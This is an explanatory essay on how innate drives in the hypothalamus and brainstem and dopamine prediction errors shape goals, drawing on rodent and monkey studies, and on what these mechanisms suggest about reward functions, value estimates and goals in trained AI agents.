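# Where goals are located in brains, and what that suggests about goals in trained AI agents

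## What counts as a goal, in a brain and in a trained network

A goal is an outcome that a person, an animal or a machine acts to bring about. One proposal traces much of what people want to small, largely inborn circuits deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, the circuits register some situations as good or bad for the body and for social life, and their signals train the cortex, the large folded sheet where people do most of their learning and thinking. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out the proposal at length. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he concludes that a future AI system built on the brain's principles would have a slot in its code for a reward function, and that its motives would grow from whatever its programmers put there.

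Whether the proposal is right depends a good deal on what "goal" means. The word has at least four senses, which can refer to different things even during a single walk to buy bread.

### A walk to the bakery

A person leaves work hungry at half past five and sets off for a particular bakery, which closes at six.

Hunger is an innate drive, a genetically specified circuit that makes some situations rewarding or aversive without prior learning. It makes food rewarding when the body is short of energy. Even this simple drive has parts. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) reports that the activity of one group of neurons encoded the need for food and that of another encoded the motivation to eat.

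The person passes two other shops on the way because earlier visits to this one went well. That preference is a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation, thought or action. It persists when the person is full or asleep because the connections that would produce the prediction remain.

A person who is trying to reach a bakery before six has an active goal, an outcome they represent now and use to choose actions. Dolan and Dayan's *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) gives a stricter laboratory definition: behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of how an action leads to its consequences, and if the animal desires those consequences at the moment of choice. For example, the person going to the bakery takes another street when roadworks close the usual one. Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction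 in behavior* (2021) describes habits as actions that may eventually get an animal to a goal but that it performs without the goal in memory. Someone who sets out for the bakery on a day off and turns towards the office by mistake has acted from habit.

Finally, the person has resolved to eat less sugar. This is an endorsed value, something that a person or system, on reflection, wants to keep wanting. At the counter, the craving for a cinnamon bun may well be stronger than the resolve, but the person would gladly take a pill that removed the craving and would refuse one that removed the resolve.

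Philosophers disagree about which of these things counts as desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that desiring tea means being disposed to get some, and any warm feelings about tea are incidental. Rival theories define desire by pleasure or by its role in reward-based learning. Someone who holds the first theory will look for desires in whatever produces action, while someone who ties desire to reward will look in the brain's reward circuitry. Some of the disagreement about where goals are located therefore comes from using different definitions.

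### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex is the outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres. It contains about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. People depend on it for perception, language and planning. The walker's knowledge of streets and closing times is largely in the cortex.

The striatum lies beneath the cortex and is the largest of the deep structures called the basal ganglia. It receives input from most of the cortex and sends its output, through intermediate structures, back to the frontal lobe and down to the brainstem. These loops help start movements and make practised ones automatic. The lower part of the striatum, chiefly the nucleus accumbens, is central to reward and motivation, according to *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*. Byrnes places the brain's learned value estimates in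 the striatum.

The hypothalamus sits under the thalamus, near the base of the brain, and makes up only 0.3% of the brain's weight (*Hypothalamic Microglia as Dual Hubs Orchestrating Local and Systemic Homeostasis*). It controls the pituitary gland and, through it, much of the hormone system. Among other functions, it also regulates feeding, thirst, body temperature, sleep, puberty and mood (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025, *From identity to function*).

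The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. From top to bottom, it consists of the midbrain, pons and medulla. It keeps breathing and circulation going and also handles pain and arousal. According to *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI*, the medulla averages 14 millimetres across, and many of the brainstem's cell clusters measure less than one millimetre. Structures that small are hard to study with scanners in living people.

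The midbrain also contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons, which release the chemical messenger dopamine. Humans have roughly 500,000 dopamine neurons, according to *In vitro modeling of the human dopaminergic system*. Those in the midbrain lie in two neighbouring groups, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, and their fibres run forward to the striatum and cortex. The firing of some of them closely follows reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the brain predicted and the reward it received.

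### Reward, value and policy

That last idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from scored experience. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its reward function checks for checkmate, then gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero developed all its openings and sacrifices under that rule, though the rule doesn't mention either.

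Most actions pay off later, if at all, so an agent needs some way to weigh distant rewards. The standard one is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have either a snack worth 6 from a vending machine one step away or a loaf worth 10 four steps away. With γ at 0.9, the loaf counts for 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, and the agent walks on. With the same rewards but γ at 0.5, the loaf counts for 1.25, and the agent buys the snack.

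The value of a situation is the average return an agent can expect from there if it keeps acting as it does. This number is rarely known, so the agent learns an estimate and corrects it using prediction errors. The agent's policy is its learned mapping from situations to actions. Some algorithms train a value estimate and a policy together, while others train only a policy. An agent trained with only a policy can still behave very purposefully without an explicit value estimate.

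Most AI systems have separate phases for training and use. In training, rewards lead to small changes in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In use, developers normally freeze the weights and don't need to run the reward function. A trained chess network can choose good moves on a computer that has no code for awarding points. Brains don't separate learning from use, so the person at the bakery counter is still learning about the bakery. Adam Marblestone draws the same contrast in his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, writing that no current AI learns fully continuously.

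Language models go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The text supplies the right answers, so this stage requires no reward for achieving anything. Developers then usually train the network on a smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a second network trained on judgments of which reply is better, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed, but it can still take up new aims from its context (the text it is currently processing), as when a user tells it to book a table for four.

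With these terms, each sense of "goal" has at least a candidate counterpart in AI.

| Sense of "goal" | Where to look in a trained AI system | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | The reward function, which is code or a trained grader outside the network | In animals, evolution, and within a life the state of the body; in AI, an edit by the developers |
| Value estimate | A learned prediction of return, either an explicit output or a pattern of internal activity | Experience that contradicts the prediction |
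| Active goal | An internal representation of an outcome that steers the choice of actions | Success, failure or a new instruction |
| Endorsed value | No agreed counterpart; perhaps an aim that a model upholds consistently when it reasons about its own aims | Reflection and argument |

### Two subsystems

Byrnes's post *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into two parts by their role in this kind of learning. It assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a learning subsystem, made up of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which supplies rewards and other training signals and also runs its own reflexes.

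The dividing line is whether a part learns from scratch. Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026) defines such a part as one whose signals initially help the animal no more than chance would, and which becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Saying that the cortex learns from scratch is a weaker claim than calling it a blank slate, because genes still provide the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. The steering circuits can also change with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive as it wins more fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, because it has perhaps a single adjustable quantity, while a learning algorithm may have millions.

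The same kind of cortex can therefore work in very different animals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, a human's rewards gaining status, and each cortex learns from the rewards it receives.

Mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, and the circuit responsible gets its visual input from the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Byrnes argues that it could not have used the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent an approaching bird. Nor can it specify which will represent debt, soy sauce or bakeries. The brain therefore needs some further mechanism to link the steering circuits to such concepts if those circuits are to reward anything that involves them.

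The distribution of cell types offers some support for the division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain identify thousands of molecularly distinct types of neuron, and Chen and Macosko point out that the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but a much smaller set of types. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution produced detailed, special-purpose machinery for inborn behaviour and many copies of a general-purpose unit for learning. That fits Byrnes's account, but the number of cell types in a region does not show what the cells do, and a cortex with few types could still contain a lot of inborn wiring. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind has specialised modules that evolved, and Byrnes counts them among the likely opponents of his hypothesis.

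All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions. Even the lamprey, a jawless fish from the earliest surviving branch of the vertebrates, has basal ganglia with a striatum as the main input, as *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* describes. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) uses this shared structure to reject the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, which held that the human brain evolved in three successive layers: a reptilian one for basic behaviour, a limbic one for emotion and a cortex for reason. The paper also rejects the idea that these layers work independently, since emotional responses involve the cortex as well as the limbic regions and brainstem. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen complain in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) that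 the theory still appears in introductory psychology textbooks long after neurobiologists discarded it.

Byrnes also calls the triune theory rubbish, and his boundary between the learning and steering subsystems cuts across MacLean's layers. He puts the striatum, part of MacLean's reptilian layer, on the learning side with the cortex. He splits the limbic layer, placing the hippocampus on the learning side and the hypothalamus on the steering side. The first vertebrates had simpler forms of both subsystems, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. Chen and Macosko attribute compassion, social bonding and curiosity to innate drives in the steering circuits, and stress that the boundary therefore does not separate base urges from higher feelings.

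One criticism from Steffen and colleagues carries over in part to the two-subsystem account. They doubt that brain regions have clearly defined roles, and the account requires circuits in the hypothalamus to have fairly specific ones, though it does not require those circuits to work alone.

### Origin, content and dependence

The thesis that subcortical circuits set human motivation can mean three different things.

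The origin claim is that every want traces causally to innate reward. Byrnes fully accepts this, writing that all human desires, including those for justice and compassion, come "directly or indirectly" from the reward function. One of his arguments is that if MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Another is that prediction alone could teach the cortex what is the case but not what ought to be. Neither argument is decisive. The first applies to people only if the brain learns from reward in broadly the way MuZero does, and the second rests on Hume's law, a philosophical principle that Byrnes admits not everyone accepts.

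The content claim, that people want what the drives specify, can be false even if the origin claim is true. Hunger concerns energy, taste and fullness, but the person on the pavement wants rye bread from one particular shop, and no gene specifies the bread or the shop. Past rewards attached value to things that the drive cannot represent. The resolve to eat less sugar even opposes an inborn liking for sweetness. If the origin claim is true, that resolve must have come from some other drive, perhaps one behind the fear of illness or the wish for a partner's approval. Byrnes himself rejects the content claim. In his account, an explicit goal such as getting out of debt comes from innate drives and learned content together.

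According to the dependence claim, a want disappears when its drive is removed. Suppose the walker eats a large sandwich on the way to the bakery and is no longer hungry. They may well turn back. But if they have promised a neighbour a loaf, they will still want to reach the bakery in time, even though hunger first taught them to value it. A defender can reply that some social drive has taken over, but this replaces the original claim with a weaker one, that every want needs the present support of some drive.

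The MuZero example cannot settle even the weaker version, because Byrnes's thought experiment removes the reward before any learning has happened. If the reward is removed after learning, the result depends on whether training continues. With frozen weights, the program plays as before. If training continues with every reward at zero, its value estimates fall towards zero as its predictions keep failing, and nothing maintains its skill.

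In animals, experimenters test dependence by devaluation. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes the usual procedure, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food, eat as much of that food as they like, and then can press the lever again but get no food. A rat that now presses less had been pressing to get the food, which it no longer wants. A rat that presses as much as before is continuing without the drive, but this is weak evidence against dependence, because its pressing is a habit, which involves no active goal and so perhaps no want.

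Results in people are even harder to interpret. Long training turns goal-directed actions into habits in animals, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that researchers have struggled to reproduce this shift in humans. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the procedure does not make the outcome undesirable enough, participants who still want it will appear to be acting out of habit. An observer who sees the walker keep going after the sandwich has the same problem, since the walker may be acting out of habit, may be keeping a promise, or may still want bread.

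## Innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Most of the evidence about innate drives comes from experiments on mice and rats. Experimenters can switch hunger on in a full mouse, or off in a starving one, and see what changes. Such interventions are useful because it is hard to tell from observation alone whether a person who has just eaten still wants food.

### Testing for an innate drive

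If a group of neurons produces hunger, those neurons should be more active when the body lacks energy. Switching them on should make a full animal eat, and silencing them should stop a hungry one from eating. A circuit that only moves the jaw might pass those last two tests, so researchers also need to test whether the neurons change what the animal later seeks or avoids. If the drive is innate, it must also work the first time the need arises, before the animal could have learned what relieves it.

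Few experiments meet that last condition, because adult mice have already eaten many meals. Newborns have also had experiences that could matter. *The Experience of Being Born* argues against calling suckling innate, as many people do because babies can do it at birth. It points out that such behaviours vary a great deal, and that experiments have traced supposedly instinctive behaviours to various kinds of earlier experience. It uses the word "congenital" instead, which describes only what is present at birth. This objection is stronger against claims about behaviour than against claims about drives, because a baby might have to learn how to suckle without having to learn to like milk.

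### Hunger neurons

The best-studied hunger circuit in mice starts with AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related protein, which they release. They are found only in the arcuate nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, fasting activates them, and they respond to low glucose and to hormones such as leptin and ghrelin. Artificially activating them makes full mice eat voraciously, as Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025) note in *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*.

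It is less clear that mice need these neurons to eat. In some experiments, mice that lose them in adulthood starve to death, but Cassano and colleagues point out that other studies find no drop in eating. Mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally, apparently because a brain that develops without these neurons can drive feeding in another way.

Cassano and colleagues also separated the reward of eating from its nutritional benefit. They restricted mice to 40% of their usual food and gave them a bottle of saccharin solution, which is sweet but has no calories, for four hours before each daily ration. Over several days the underfed mice drank more and more of it, while freely fed mice did not. Activating the AgRP neurons made full mice drink more saccharin, and inhibiting them made underfed mice drink less.

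Activity in these neurons is unpleasant for the animal. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places experienced while the neurons were inhibited. This distinguishes a drive from a feeding reflex, because the neurons changed what the animals sought later. Activating thirst neurons also taught mice avoidance. On this account, a hungry mouse learns to like whatever accompanies relief from hunger.

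The relief comes before the mouse eats, which raises a difficulty. Betley and colleagues saw AgRP activity drop quickly at the mere sign of food. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* reports that AgRP activity in fasted mice began to fall when they set off to look for food, and rose again when the food became inaccessible. The neurons therefore seem to track the shortage the animal can expect, given what it has found. But if relief were all that mattered, a mouse would get much of its reward from finding food and would have less reason to eat it.

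*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports an experiment in which researchers stimulated AgRP neurons in mice and offered food only after the stimulation ended. The mice developed a strong preference for that food, and a single pairing was enough to make them overeat it later. Some effect of the neurons' activity must therefore outlast the activity and make food attractive.

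### From hunger to dopamine

*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how hunger can be unpleasant and still make eating more rewarding. The researchers gave the AgRP neurons of mice an artificial receptor that let an injected drug activate them, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens through an optical fibre. Without food in the cage, activating the neurons made brief dopamine bursts somewhat more frequent but did not raise the average level. When the researchers then gave the mice chow, the dopamine response was much larger than without the activation. In underfed mice, silencing the AgRP neurons markedly reduced the dopamine response to food.

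Activating the neurons lowered the dopamine response to cocaine and made no significant difference to the response to a plastic laboratory tube. Unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets produced a modest response in the first session and a much larger one two days later, after the mice had eaten some. So hunger may be innate, but a mouse still has to learn which objects are food before hunger can fully amplify the dopamine response to them.

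AgRP neurons have no direct connections to the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, so the team looked for an indirect effect. An hour after activating the AgRP neurons, they cut slices of midbrain and counted the small spontaneous currents that inhibitory inputs cause in dopamine neurons. Across 31 cells from 12 mice, these currents occurred an estimated 1.32 times a second in the controls and 0.62 times a second after the activation, a fall of 53% (95% confidence interval 19% to 73%). The size of the currents and the excitatory inputs did not change. AgRP neurons apparently reduce the inhibition of dopamine neurons without making them fire, which would explain why so little happens until food appears.

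To find the route, Bacharach and colleagues stimulated AgRP fibres separately in six of the regions they reach. Stimulating those in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus increased the dopamine response most. AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, among other substances, and infusing it there had a similar effect. Neuropeptide Y inhibits cells that carry the Y1 receptor. When the researchers silenced those cells directly, the mice again released more dopamine at the sight of food and ate more.

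Bacharach and colleagues suggest that the Y1 cells normally excite inhibitory neurons next to the dopamine neurons, but they have not tested this final link. If so, when the Y1 cells are quiet, the inhibitory neurons would inhibit the dopamine neurons less. The proposed circuit also does not explain why the effect is limited to food. Some dopamine neurons may respond only to food, or hunger may change how more general dopamine neurons handle food-related signals.

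The extra dopamine did affect how much the mice ate. When the researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for about the first five minutes after food arrived, mice with activated AgRP neurons ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the same neurons ten minutes later made no difference. In another version, the light came on whenever a mouse was within two inches of the pellet. The mice approached the food as often as before but ate much less of it.

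Dopamine is probably only one way these neurons promote eating. Stimulating AgRP fibres in the lateral hypothalamus made mice eat more with no significant change in dopamine. Mice bred to lack both agouti-related protein and neuropeptide Y also feed normally, according to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*. That is surprising if neuropeptide Y links hunger to reward, unless the brain compensates when it develops without neuropeptide Y, as it seems to when the neurons themselves are missing from birth.

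### Reward as a return towards a set point

In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides how much each outcome is worth. For an animal, the worth of a loaf depends on the state of its body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built that dependence into the reward itself. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) set out the theory in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Each bodily quantity has a set point, the drive is a measure of the distance from it, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the drive falls. For a single quantity and squared distance, this gives:

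D(H) = (H* − H)²

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the current level, H* is the set point, K is the amount that the outcome adds, and r is the reward. With a set point of 100, a meal that adds 20 units has these effects:

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 900 | 100 | +800 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

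The same meal is very good for a hungry animal, neutral for one at 90 and bad for one that is nearly full.

An agent with this reward gains nothing by starving itself in order to enjoy being fed. Going from 90 down to 70 gives a reward of −800, and the meal that takes it back to 90 gives +800, so the two cancel. If the agent also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the meal adds only 720 and the total is −80. Yoshida and colleagues give the general result that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

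The formula fits the finding that hunger amplifies the dopamine response to food. It fits less well with the response to saccharin, which adds no energy and so should produce no reward. The brain may instead reward the effect it expects from a taste, since sweetness usually comes with calories. AgRP activity falls before a mouse has eaten, which gives this explanation some support. If so, the reward depends on the brain's estimate of what is good for the body, and saccharin shows that this estimate can be wrong. The exponent in the formula is a modelling choice that no experiment described here measured.

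### A craving for a disgusting taste

A hungry mouse can draw on its memory of earlier meals, so we cannot tell from its behaviour how much of its drive to eat existed before learning. Salt appetite allows a cleaner test. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that laboratory animals eat so much sodium that they almost never run short of it, so an experimenter can give a rat the first sodium deficiency of its life.

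For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 female rats with thin tubes that delivered fluid straight into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat received a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

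After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no fluid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and chewed it, though none had tasted the salt since the injections. They responded no more strongly to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third lever. When they did taste the salt later that day, they showed far more of the tongue and paw movements that go with pleasant tastes. Days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

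A stored value estimate cannot explain why the rats approached the lever, because everything they had learned about its consequences was bad. They had learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their bodily state determined whether that taste was good. Since they had never needed salt before, the link between a salty taste and a sodium shortage must already have been in place. The experiment is strong evidence for an innate drive in the sense that the hunger studies leave open.

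Robinson and Berridge describe the effect with an equation that adds the body's state to a learned value. Leaving out later rewards, the pull of a cue is r + log κ, where r is the learned value and κ represents the current state. In the ordinary state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a cue with a learned value of −2 stays at −2. If deficiency raised κ to about 148, whose natural logarithm is 5, the same cue would rise to +3. The equation reproduces the change from negative to positive but not its selectivity, because a single κ would make the sugar lever and the third lever more attractive too. The homeostatic formula avoids this problem by tracking each need separately. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this formula to salt.

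The drive did not always make rats work for salt. In some earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge discuss, newly salt-deficient rats did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it while deficient. In others, rats did press a lever that they associated with salt. A cue strongly linked to the taste seems to become attractive at once, while rats may need to taste salt in the deficient state before they will act on a plan to obtain it.

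Different drives also use dopamine differently, so findings about the hunger circuit don't all apply to other drives, such as salt appetite. Bacharach and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens with the drug flupentixol reduced the eating that AgRP neurons caused. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the same treatment had no effect on salt appetite, even though the response of dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance.

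### Animals and children without a cortex

If the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives, an animal should keep them when it loses its cortex, and rats largely do. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, rats that have lost nearly all of their neocortex, the main part of the cortex, still feed, groom, swim and fight, and rats that have lost more than 95% of it still mate. They often do these things at the wrong time or place. They can still learn simple associations between a cue and a response, but they have trouble with tasks that depend on place or context.

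The nearest human case is hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The brainstem, thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum usually survive, and sometimes so does a piece of cortex at the back of the head, according to *A rare variation of hydranencephaly*. Most affected children die before birth. According to *Hydranencephaly*, survivors can usually suck and swallow at first, but within days they develop seizures and severe loss of muscle tone, and later serious visual, motor and cognitive disabilities.

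Observers disagree about how much mental life these children have. The neuroscientist Merker (2007) read more than 26,000 messages from an internet group for their parents and carers, then spent a week with five of the families, whose children were ten months to five years old. In a passage reproduced in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he agrees with an earlier study of four such children, which found all four conscious and responsive to their surroundings. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses an argument based on the children's different emotional reactions to their main carer and to strangers. The essay *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* holds instead that severe damage to the human cortex removes every sign of awareness and intentional activity, and that primates depend on their cortex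 far more than rats do.

Reports from a few families who volunteered through a support group cannot settle the question. A parent who knows a child well may read too much into a smile, or may notice something a stranger would miss. Even if the parents are right, the hypothalamus is not acting alone, because the striatum, part of Byrnes's learning subsystem, usually survives. A child who can tell a carer from a stranger has also learned something. The rats and the children are good evidence that basic drives do not need a cortex, but they do not show that the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce motivated behaviour alone.

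### Rewards or reflexes

The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many cell types, and feeding, drinking and salt appetite account for a small share of them. Chen and Macosko take that variety as a sign that these regions hold a large, detailed reward function. They compare the regions to the part of a company's software that handles tax codes and compliance checks, where programmers have to write out every special case.

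But their own example of such a special case is swallowing. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and adjust to breathing so that food does not enter the airway. Evolution has to specify this in detail, yet a person can swallow without finding anything rewarding. Hundreds of similar reflexes could fill the hypothalamus and brainstem with distinct cell types, even if only a few of those types had anything to do with reward. So we can't infer from the variety of cell types what share of the circuitry signals to the cortex and striatum what to pursue.

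To answer that, researchers have to test cell types one at a time, as Betley and colleagues did with AgRP neurons, and see whether activating them changes what an animal seeks afterwards. For thirst, *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* describes a group of neurons that are necessary and sufficient for drinking and whose stimulation is unpleasant. Chen and Macosko add rodent studies in which stimulating particular cells produced signs of itch, nausea, air hunger or the experience of social isolation. Not all of these cells belong to the steering subsystem, since the study they cite for air hunger concerns sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain. The same cells may also both drive immediate behaviour and shape later preferences. AgRP neurons, for example, prompt a mouse to eat now and affect which flavours it prefers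 next week. It is reasonable to conclude that these regions contain a reward function of unknown size for some bodily needs, along with a lot of reflex circuitry.

### Human wants

Nearly all the detailed evidence above comes from rodents, and most of it concerns food, water or salt. Some of it probably applies to people. For example, Bacharach and colleagues cite studies in which fasting increased people's neural and behavioural responses to food. But nobody has traced a human desire from one type of hypothalamic neuron to a dopamine response and then to a choice.

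The most direct human evidence comes from patients with electrodes in the brain. Chen and Macosko cite case reports in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity, which makes it hard to argue that these regions deal only with bodily needs such as hunger. However, an electrode also affects fibres passing through the area, so the feeling may originate elsewhere. The same list includes déjà vu, which looks more like a disturbance of memory than a drive. Stimulation can't explain what a feeling is about, either. People are ashamed of particular things, such as a debt or an unkind remark, and proposals about social drives have to explain how an inborn circuit comes to respond to them.

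Drugs offer a less invasive way to alter wants. GLP-1 receptor agonists, the class that includes the weight-loss drug semaglutide, imitate a hormone that the gut releases after meals. Chen and Macosko report that these drugs have recently also had clinical success against addiction. For someone who wants to give up drinking, such a drug resembles the imaginary pill that would remove the craving for a cinnamon bun. It can weaken the desire to drink without any new argument, and the person may have taken it because that desire conflicted with their endorsed values.

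This supports the dependence claim for at least some cravings, which seem to need continuing chemical support. It is weaker evidence that the support comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hundreds of cell populations there carry the GLP-1 receptor, and studies link it to drug aversion, relapse and the immediate reward of drug use. But the receptor also affects craving through the nucleus accumbens and influences the attraction of familiar places and cues through the hippocampus, and both of these regions belong to the learning subsystem. A patient's dose reaches receptors in all these regions, so a craving that fades could have lost its innate support, its learned support or both.

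## How dopamine turns rewards into learned wants

Hunger makes bread rewarding, but the walker's preference for one bakery over two other shops is a learned value estimate. Researchers have tied this sense of "goal" to dopamine more closely than the other three.

### The prediction error

Computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe it as an extension of older theories of animal learning to events that unfold in time. At each step, the learner compares what it has found with what it had predicted:

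δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the value estimate for the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the estimate for the situation it is entering, and γ is the discount factor. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

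Suppose a tone comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and α is 0.1. Nothing of value follows the juice, so V(next) is 0 and the error is the reward minus the estimate.

| Trial | Estimate before | Reward | Error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.90 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1 | +0.81 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1 | +0.39 | 0.65 |
| 11, no juice | 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.59 |

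Each rewarded trial moves the estimate a tenth of the way from its current value to 1, so after n rewarded trials it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. When the juice doesn't come on trial 11, the prediction error is negative and the estimate drops.

The term V(next) allows learning at moments when no reward arrives. Suppose that after trial 10 a light starts to come on before the tone. With γ at 0.9, the error when the tone follows the light is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, and the estimate for the light rises from 0 to about 0.06. In this way, value spreads backwards from a reward to the events that lead up to it. A street corner can become attractive because it leads to a shop door, even to someone who has never eaten anything at the corner.

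An experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin in the 1960s had already suggested that learning depends more on prediction errors than on pairing a cue with an outcome. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue with it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it every time. The formula gives the same result because the first cue already fully predicts the outcome, leaving no error to learn from.

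### Recordings from monkeys

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the formula with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments behaved much as the theory predicts. They fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, as on trial 1. Once the monkeys fully expected the reward, it no longer changed the neurons' firing. The neurons responded to the cue instead, because the cue comes without warning and so produces a positive error. When the experimenters withheld an expected reward, the neurons fired less than usual, matching the negative error on trial 11.

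The timing of dopamine neurons' firing also matches errors in reward prediction. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward comes late, the neurons pause when it was due and fire in a burst when it arrives. The pauses measure the error less well than the bursts because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later task with several steps, in which the firing of monkeys' dopamine neurons tracked the difference between the predicted and actual sum of several future rewards.

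Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 by repeating Kamin's experiment, but they used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, which supplied the missing burst. This time the rats learned about the second cue. Other researchers have produced the effects of a negative error by briefly silencing the neurons.

### From cortex to striatum

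Dopamine neurons send much the same signal to large parts of the striatum and frontal cortex (Schultz, 2015, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*). The signal's effects are clearest in the striatum, where fibres from the cortex bring information about what the animal is sensing and doing. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which binds to D1 receptors on one class of striatal cells and strengthens the connections from whichever inputs were active just before the reward (*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*). When an expected reward fails to come, the drop in dopamine weakens the connections (*How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?*).

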